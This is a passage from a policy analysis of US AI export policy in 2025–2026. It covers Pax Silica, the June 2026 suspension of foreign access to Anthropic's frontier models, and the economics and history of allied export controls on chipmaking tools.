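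The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration did not replace the rule with another general system, so each government had to negotiate for itself. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose imports of AI chips the rule would have capped, benefited greatly. On 15 May, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a partnership on AI and a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus.

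### Selling the whole package

In an executive order of July 2025, Trump made exports the centre of the policy. He asked groups of companies to offer foreign buyers "full-stack" packages of chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications, and directed federal agencies to help with finance and diplomacy. A hospital system or ministry abroad could then buy all of these from one consortium.

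According to *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of a commission convened by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, officials also announced financing through the World Bank and American agencies in February 2026. They announced a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help public services abroad use AI, and promised to build partner countries' leading AI companies into the packages.

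That last promise responds to the programme's main weakness, which is that a country that buys everything from American suppliers has to replace everything if Washington cuts it off. The commission says that offering allies only American-made packages won't work with Europe. It suggests an "allied stack" combining American technology with what others do better, such as chip fabrication and high-bandwidth memory. Officials say they want partners' companies in the programme, but the commission found allies still sceptical of American intentions.

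### Pax Silica on paper

Pax Silica covers more of the supply chain than the export programme, from mines to AI models, but commits its participants to less. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is about 500 words long, the signatories "recognize", "encourage", "support" and "seek" various things. They will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. They also consider it important to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, wording that lets each country keep its own policy. The declaration contains no quantities, deadlines or budget, and no procedure for settling disputes or removing members. Singapore's digital ministry called it non-binding two days after the summit where it was agreed (MDDI, 2025).

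Seven countries initially signed Pax Silica: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. Qatar and the UAE joined in January and India soon after. In June the State Department announced another group of signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama.

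Members have not always agreed on the group's purpose. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Indian media presented it as a semiconductor club, and some commentators expected members to be able to enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department maintained that the group was mainly about AI.

Thirty-five countries have also signed a separate statement on AI opportunities, which some news outlets have confused with membership. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement's signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This commitment is closer to a real request than anything in the original declaration, because it concerns domestic policy.

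The EU's signing of Pax Silica shows that Washington gave up binding duties for a larger membership. France was the loudest sceptic and described the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. There were also worries about the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the European Commission consulted the State Department and then confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding and would not interfere with EU decisions. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026. A binding version would have been more useful to the United States, but the EU might well have refused it.

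The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the pact matters even though it imposes no duties, because it separates allies from clients. Both can buy American chips and services, but in a crisis allies would have priority, and Washington would decide who counted as an ally. American officials may use the pact that way. But membership doesn't guarantee equal treatment even in ordinary times. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet in November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there.

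### Pax Silica's projects

The projects so far are small or still only planned. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. By comparison, Europe's chip programme has mobilised more than €43 billion, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from the records it examined how much of the $250 million, if any, the government had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the think tank ORF America, Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE as proposed investors, but says nobody had yet announced a clear public-private partnership.

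A customs system planned for Panama would give shipments a cryptographic identity, use AI to decide which ones to inspect, and speed trusted companies through. The State Department offered up to $50 million, although the official grant listing put total funding at $0, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract. Bean expects the system to help enforce export controls if it spreads to other countries. It would also give whoever runs it a detailed view of their partners' trade, the kind of power Farrell and Newman describe. The UAE has proposed a related platform to verify where advanced American chips are and who may use them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

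The largest planned site is an industrial hub in the Philippines, covering about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that the hub might use up to 90 million litres of water a day and that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against it. Farmers, students and activists fear water and power shortages and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Partner governments are also accountable at home, so one that agrees to host part of an American supply chain still has to persuade the people who live near it.

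On 15 November 2026, ten governments (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE) went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They named what they intend to protect, including ports, energy systems, communications networks, and sensitive technologies and the knowledge needed to make them. They also planned five working groups. These could turn general statements into joint lists of controlled goods or shared inspections, but at the time of signing they did not include the Netherlands, Taiwan or the EU. Maxwell reports that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

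### Whether Pax Silica is a group of democracies

The Pax Silica Declaration does not mention democracy, elections or human rights. Its standards for partners are trust, which it does not define, and a commitment to fair market practices. Voters in Qatar and the UAE cannot replace their rulers, who are hereditary monarchs. International observers have never judged a presidential election in Kazakhstan to be free and fair, and one party has governed Singapore since 1959. Canada, a democracy on every list in the early proposals, is not a member. Bean mentions the absence of Canada and Mexico among the main criticisms of the pact.

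Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed the initiative. He said that by signing the same document, Israel and Qatar had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

There are good reasons to include the Gulf states. They have the money and energy that data centres need in large amounts. They could also buy from China if the United States turned them away, and the Atlantic Council's commission observes that the UAE has carefully balanced its relations with both powers. The Elcano Royal Institute lists the UAE among the routes by which smuggled chips have reached China, and the UAE would close that route if it let others verify the location of its chips.

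These reasons all concern the lead over China and don't address the fear that AI will automate repression. A data centre in Abu Dhabi full of American chips can analyse a population's messages as well as one in Shanghai can. American companies could forbid this in their contracts or refuse to run such services, and Washington could make that a condition of a chip licence, but the declaration contains no such condition. Pax Silica is better described as an economic security group with many democratic members. Governments that join it accept no limit on how they use AI against their own citizens.

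### The case that American leadership is indispensable

The Atlantic Council's commission argues that allies need the United States and that the United States is stronger with them. The country has more computing power than any other and could supply it to partners that can't build enough. The commission expects that China would fill the gap if the United States withdrew from AI safety and from the bodies that set technical standards. It cites China's Digital Silk Road, which offers developing countries digital infrastructure built on Chinese technology. The commission says the programme brings Chinese ideas about government control of data into those countries' systems.

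The commissioners included executives from Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic, all of which would gain if allies bought more American AI. But the claim about computing power is easy to check. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so no other democracy can replace it for the next few years. Probably no other ally could enforce chip controls around the world either, since most have no legal equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

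The argument for American leadership is weaker on standards and safety. Britain also evaluates frontier models, and the EU has binding rules for them, while Congress has passed none. Allies could lead in these areas without the United States, although they would still need American companies to cooperate.

The commission compares the task to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dozens of states signed under American leadership in 1968. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that Pax Silica gives its members no rights. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty accepted inspections and in return got a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology.

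### What tariffs and territorial threats have done to trust

Even this commission calls allies' worries about depending on the United States reasonable, including the fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. It attributes some of their scepticism to American involvement in territorial disputes.

In January 2025, shortly before taking office, Trump refused to rule out military or economic coercion to gain control of the Panama Canal and Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. He also talked of making Canada the 51st American state. In April 2025 he announced tariffs of 20% on the EU, 24% on Japan, 25% on South Korea and 32% on Taiwan, but exempted semiconductors. These places supply the lithography machines, the memory and the finished chips. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for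 Greenland, including the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, and dropped the threat within days.

The pressure from American tariffs produced concessions. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones. On paper, this is more than it later agreed to in Pax Silica. If leadership is judged only by what allies sign, the tariffs were a partial success.

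Agreements reached this way may not last, because they give allies a reason to reduce their dependence on the United States while they comply. France and Germany's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), dated eight days before the EU joined Pax Silica, calls for strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty. The same month, the European Commission proposed to bar cloud companies that fail its sovereignty criteria from sensitive government contracts. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said "We cannot afford to depend on others" for essential technologies, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness*. The Commission sees no contradiction between this goal and joining Pax Silica. Its notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), says that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's technological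 sovereignty.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in July 2025, 55% of Canadians named the United States as their country's most important ally and 59% named it as the greatest threat. Their prime minister, Mark Carney, had said in March that the old relationship of deepening economic integration and close military cooperation was over. Pew also found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The 10-point gap between the United States and China is smaller than the argument for democratic leadership would suggest.

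Abrupt changes in AI policy have probably done some damage to American leadership. Within a year of issuing the Diffusion Rule, the United States had dropped the rule's ranking of partners and authorised exports of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, while still asking allies to restrict their own sales. A leader that relaxes its own controls stops contributing to the shared good, and an ally that gives up revenue may reasonably wonder whether American companies will collect it instead. The Dutch government had already restricted exports at Washington's request when it objected to the MATCH Act.

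Pax Silica more than tripled in size during these disputes, but this is weak evidence that allies still trust the United States. Signing required almost nothing of them, and a government that fears an American cut-off has a particular reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Allies' spending and laws are better evidence, though that evidence is mixed. The Atlantic Council's commission found that, as of early 2026, favouritism by allied governments towards local suppliers over American ones was still more a risk than a reality. Europe's cloud proposal would begin to make it a reality if it becomes law.

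The commission wants the United States to present itself as reliable rather than superior, and to agree with allies on plans to keep their AI services running in a crisis. Such plans would be useful, but allies would still have to believe that the United States would follow them. Because a president can quickly announce a tariff or suspend a licence, a dependable promise of access would have to limit what a president can do without Congress, and neither the export programme nor Pax Silica sets such a limit.

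## The American suspension of foreign access to AI models in June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, an export order kept foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models. It was the first time the US government had used export law to block access to an AI model, and the order applied to both allies and adversaries.

### Project Glasswing abroad

Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both those who secure computer systems and those who break into them. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added about 150 members, bringing the total to around 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new members worked in fields such as power, health care and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+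 Countries* reproduces a list of their home countries that includes Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO reportedly joined too, and each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements (9to5Mac, 2026).

On the same day, the White House published an executive order that invited developers to show the US government their most capable models before any other partner saw them. Participation was voluntary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the threshold for deciding which models the order covers is classified.

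A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block much of the cyber work. Only approved cyber defenders and infrastructure operators got access to Mythos 5. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told senior officials about a way around those safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by the government's account Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to the law firm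 HSF Kramer (2026).

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable into their work lost it without warning.

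The American companies Dragos and Cisco, which were among Anthropic's earliest partners, kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is probably why the companies kept the preview.

### How a licence requirement can apply to a model

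Most American export controls appear in public lists, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the bureau had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China.

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

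The order also reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer in San Francisco therefore needs the same licence as one in Paris, unless she is a lawful permanent resident. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal commentary, raises the concern that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

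It is less clear that using a model counts as an export, since the customer never receives its weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its authority. The House of Representatives had passed its bill on remote access that January because many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power.

The government might answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That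 would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards could not reliably stop them. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse the models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. If the flaw was as serious as officials believed, there was a good case for acting the same day, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable.

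Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to the statement, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favours Anthropic's version, though much of it comes from the company, and the letter gave no details that outsiders could check.

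Critics also objected to sorting users by nationality. A French engineer protecting a hospital lost access to the model because of her passport, while the order did nothing about American criminals. One former US official called the policy "absurd" because Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

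Many European politicians described the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that the administration wanted the models offline for everyone and used the only legal tool that worked at once. Export law applies to foreigners, so the order did too. Other emergency powers would have required a threat from abroad or were designed to direct production rather than stop it. His explanation fits the first two weeks well, since Americans lost the models too, but it doesn't explain why American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

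### What allies asked for

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt British users. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". Officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The refusal matters because Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and its own institute had tested the model.

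The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised the idea of "trusted partners" with Lutnick. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, by Rose, Rinke and Payne, reported from diplomatic sources that these partners could be countries or companies and would keep access to advanced American models.

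The leaders then had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller AI companies. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The G7 agreed to share data and develop common methods for assessing models, and to exchange more information about cyber risks. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes these commitments, none of which concerns access.

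Leaders were blunter outside the meeting. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist", though he welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes his warning that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" afterwards.

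The European Commission avoided a quarrel. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said at the lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely. A Commission spokesman said the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. On 25 June, with the suspension still in force, the Commission signed the non-binding Pax Silica declaration.

### How access returned

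The government relaxed the order in two steps:

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Approved cyber defenders and infrastructure operators | The general public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved American organisations | Nobody |
| 1 July | Organisations that Anthropic approved, with no export licence needed | The general public, worldwide |

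On 26 June, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included many of America's largest companies, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A German engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the German government could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) cites the letter as reserving Lutnick's right to change the list "at any time".

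On the same day, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. It said the government had asked it to start with a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. The request was not a published order, but Winter-Levy writes that the administration appeared to "strong-arm" the company. Refusing would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

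Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, among other commitments reported by DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara a week later, on 7 and 8 July. Before the summit, an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they disagree. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. However, a senator can't stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

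### Access since July

The White House continued to influence who could use new models after it lifted the controls. By mid-July it was deciding which companies got early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). By September there was a "trusted partner" programme, but it was for companies that wanted models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders did not understand how it worked. The programme therefore fell well short of the guarantee for allied countries that diplomats had discussed at Evian.

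Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials saw this as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Later that month it emerged that the White House wanted American officials to review new models before AISI tested them, because the developers were American (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 11 October the administration had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

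ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The end of the licence requirement in June had removed the legal obstacle, but foreign institutions still needed Anthropic's agreement to get access to the model.

### The commitment problem

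The United States would like allies to buy American AI instead of spending heavily to develop their own. Many allies might accept, since the American models are better. But an ally that gives up its alternatives becomes easier to pressure, and it knows this beforehand. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the stronger side may later have no interest in keeping a promise that both sides want now.

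Suppose access to American models is worth 10 a year to an ally, and its own weaker models would be worth 6. If American access ends, the ally loses 4 if it still has its own models, but the full 10 if it has closed them down. Closing them would therefore let the United States demand much more in return for continued access. A cautious ally may keep paying for weaker models that it would otherwise close, which reduces American companies' sales. The United States therefore also loses when it can't credibly promise to maintain access.

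Anthropic can't protect its customers from such an order. It had chosen its Glasswing partners, checked their security and announced their access, and ten days later it had to comply with the order. Customers can rely on a contract with an AI company only as far as the company's government allows. None of the later arrangements binds the US government. Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended one licence requirement without ruling out another, and the trusted partner programme is at the administration's discretion.

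Allies have some protection because the United States would also harm itself by breaking its word. Macron's threat to stop buying American models matters to companies that need foreign revenue. Mensch argued at Evian that mutual dependence in supply chains would keep the new economy stable. An ally that makes something the United States needs can retaliate, but retaliation is slow, and a letter suspending access can take effect in an evening. A president who thinks national security is at stake may also accept the commercial loss.

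### What 18 days can show about future conduct

The episode showed that the US government can cut off access to a frontier model worldwide within hours, without a vote in Congress or a court hearing. Britain received no exemption, even though it is an ally. Both points hold whether or not the officials were right about the flaw.

The June 2026 suspension provides little evidence about how often such suspensions will happen. In the roughly 3.75 years from GPT-4's release to December 2026, the United States formally suspended foreign access to American frontier models once. If suspensions came randomly at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about one every 150 years to three every two years. The real rate probably isn't constant, because models with strong cyber abilities are new. Winter-Levy expects more aggressive restrictions if AI progress speeds up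 and the best models pull further ahead.

The June order is weak evidence that Washington would cut off an ally to win a trade or territorial dispute, because the available accounts describe no demand on allied governments in exchange for restoring the models. Other American pressure on allies still makes that fear reasonable.

The quick reversal is not very reassuring either. Anthropic's shutdown hurt American customers, who had strong reason to press for an end to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to identify users who are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If AI developers build the same ability into their services, the government could suspend foreign access without cutting off Americans. Allies would then lose their most useful advocates in Washington, and a suspension could last much longer than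 18 days.

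## Why allies disagree over chipmaking exports

American law gave Washington direct power over who could use Mythos. Washington has less power over chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies build many of them and answer first to their own governments. It has spent years asking those governments to block more sales to China. By December 2026, Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would overrule them if they declined.

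The United States needs its allies' help because an export control does little if another country sells much the same thing. In October 2022 it restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese chip factories. A factory that could no longer buy an etching machine from Lam Research, an American company, could buy one from Tokyo Electron in Japan instead. Lam would lose the sale, and the factory would be delayed only while it adapted its process to the different machine.

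### When a supplier will give up its sales

A government that weighs costs against benefits will restrict its exporters if

b·e + p > r

- b is the value it puts on the full delay that a complete ban would cause the rival.
- e is the share of that delay that its own restriction adds, given what other suppliers are doing.
- p is any reward it receives, or penalty it avoids, by restricting.
- r is the profit its companies lose.

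Suppose three allied countries each have one company making the same tool. All the numbers are invented. Sales to the rival bring a total profit of 18, split equally among the companies still selling. Each government values the full delay at 30. The rival can get most of what it needs from any one seller, so the first country to restrict adds only 5% of the delay, the next adds 15%, and the last adds 80%. There are no rewards or penalties, so p is 0.

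| Other countries already restricting | e | b·e | r | What the country does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.5 | 6 | Sells |
| One | 0.15 | 4.5 | 9 | Sells |
| Two | 0.80 | 24 | 18 | Restricts |

"None restrict" is stable, because a country that restricted alone would give up 6 for a delay worth 1.5. "All restrict" is also stable, because a country that went back to selling would gain 18 and lose 24. A ban by only two countries is unstable, because each would do better by selling again unless the third joins first. All three governments prefer a complete ban, which is worth 30 to each, to all three selling, which is worth 6. But none wants to restrict first without knowing the others will follow, so they face the same kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe between the United States and China.

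A leader can use p to move the group from one outcome to the other. A reward of 5 would bring in the first country, another 5 would bring in the second, and the third would then join without a reward. The leader could then stop the rewards, but the ban would remain fragile. If the rival threatened one country with retaliation that would lower its payoff by 7, that country would sell again, because 24 − 7 is less than 18. That would put the other two in the middle row of the table, and they would sell too. The same would happen if one government valued the delay at 22 instead of 30, or if the rival learned to make so much of the equipment itself that e fell to 0.55.

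Chipmaking tools vary in how many companies make them. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, so a Dutch ban alone causes the full delay. ASML and Nikon both make immersion machines, the most capable deep ultraviolet type, so Japan must join the Netherlands for a ban on these to work. American and Japanese companies both make etching and deposition tools, so a ban on those requires both countries.

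### CoCom and its veto

Western governments kept up a broad ban of this kind for 45 years through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1949 and met in Paris. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members had no treaty, but they agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. If one of them wanted to sell a sensitive item on the lists to the Soviet bloc or China, all the others had to approve the exception.

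In the model's terms, b was high because every member feared the Soviet army. The United States also raised p through Marshall Plan aid, which a 1951 law allowed it to withhold from countries that shipped embargoed goods.

The system weakened when members stopped agreeing about the threat. During the Korean War they adopted stricter export controls for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain saw less need for the difference after the fighting ended, and in 1957 it announced that it would treat the two countries alike. Other members soon did the same. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971, largely alone. American exporters lost sales, while China could buy most of the embargoed goods elsewhere.

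The veto helped hold the rest of the system together, because a member could give up a sale knowing that no other member could openly take it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States refused to approve exceptions for Soviet buyers, which also stopped other members from making such sales for most of the 1980s. But taking an item off the list also needed everyone's consent, so CoCom kept restricting some computers that Western shops sold to anyone.

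The veto covered only goods on CoCom's lists, and in 1982 Washington tried to go further. President Reagan wanted to stop West European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, though most of the equipment was not listed. That June he extended American controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour their contracts. Washington punished several of the companies by cutting off American supplies, then lifted the measures in November. This was an early case of extraterritorial control, in which a country applies its export rules to goods that a foreign company makes and ships from abroad. It failed because the allied governments were willing to order their companies to disobey.

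### What weak enforcement did

CoCom could not inspect a company or punish anyone, so it relied on each member to police its own exporters. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold a Soviet shipyard several large propeller-milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. To get a licence, the companies described the machines as a simpler type that CoCom allowed.

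A former employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and dropped the matter until the United States pressed them to reopen it. Japanese police made arrests in 1987, and a court later fined the company two million yen, about $16,000, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The likely punishment had been tiny compared with the value of the sale, so the company had little reason to obey a rule that its government supported in principle.

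American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which were harder to track. The machines were probably only part of the reason, because Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter, partly thanks to secrets from an American spy ring. Congress punished the companies much more heavily than the Japanese court had. In 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred the parent company, Toshiba, from most federal contracts. Japan raised its penalties and hired more inspectors. So American penalties improved an ally's enforcement, but only after the Soviet shipyard had its machines.

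### The Wassenaar Arrangement

With the Soviet Union gone, the members closed CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 and now has 42 members. Russia was a founding member, but China has never joined. Members still agree on common lists of weapons and civilian goods with military uses, but each decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. If a government approves a sale of some sensitive items that another member recently refused, it has to tell the others but doesn't need their permission.

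Wassenaar still requires unanimity to change its lists, so any member can block a new control, whereas CoCom members could use their veto to block a sale. Russia, a Wassenaar member, has had strong reason to block new controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several other members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, have therefore adopted matching national controls on technologies such as quantum computers without waiting for Wassenaar's approval.

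The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement are not united by a shared threat, and nothing in it stops one member from taking another's sales. In 2022, American officials who wanted to keep lithography machines out of China had no committee where they could ask for this, so they had to persuade each supplier's government separately. Proposals for a new CoCom among the supplier states are meant to fill this gap.

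### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands first restricted extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019, when, under American pressure, it declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China. None has ever gone there. The American controls of October 2022 made a wider agreement urgent because they left American toolmakers at a disadvantage. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington. They didn't publish it, so the Japanese and Dutch governments could present the rules that followed as their own decisions.

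Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, including tools for lithography, cleaning, etching and depositing material. The rules don't name China, but they are much looser for exports to 42 friendly countries and regions, and China isn't one of them. The Netherlands followed in September 2023 with rules that covered ASML's newer immersion machines.

Dutch law still let ASML export two older models of its machines without a licence. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over their export to advanced Chinese factories because they contained American parts. The Dutch government complained that it had been bypassed, and in September 2024 it began to require its own licence for those models. ASML then applied for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one, which made the machines no easier to sell to China but returned the decision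 to a government accountable to Dutch voters.

Washington offered a more explicit reward in December 2024. When it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to many more foreign-made tools, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries that it trusted to run similar controls. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore did not get the exemption. The exemption raised p for the Dutch and Japanese, because a government that kept its controls close to the American ones could avoid American jurisdiction over its companies. In April 2025 the Dutch added more measuring and inspection equipment to their list.

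These controls have not yet cost the companies much. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Tokyo Electron made about 44% of its sales in China in the financial year to March 2024 and around 40% in the next. Chinese factories were buying older machines that the rules still allowed, partly to stockpile them before the rules changed again, while some customers elsewhere were ordering less. The Dutch and Japanese therefore agreed to controls while r was low. Washington now wants them to stop selling China the older machines too, which would raise r.

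The American chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research also each made around two-fifths of their sales in China in early 2024. Allies can point to those sales, and to Nvidia's licences to export H200 chips to China, when told that their own companies are arming a rival.

### What China can do to the allies

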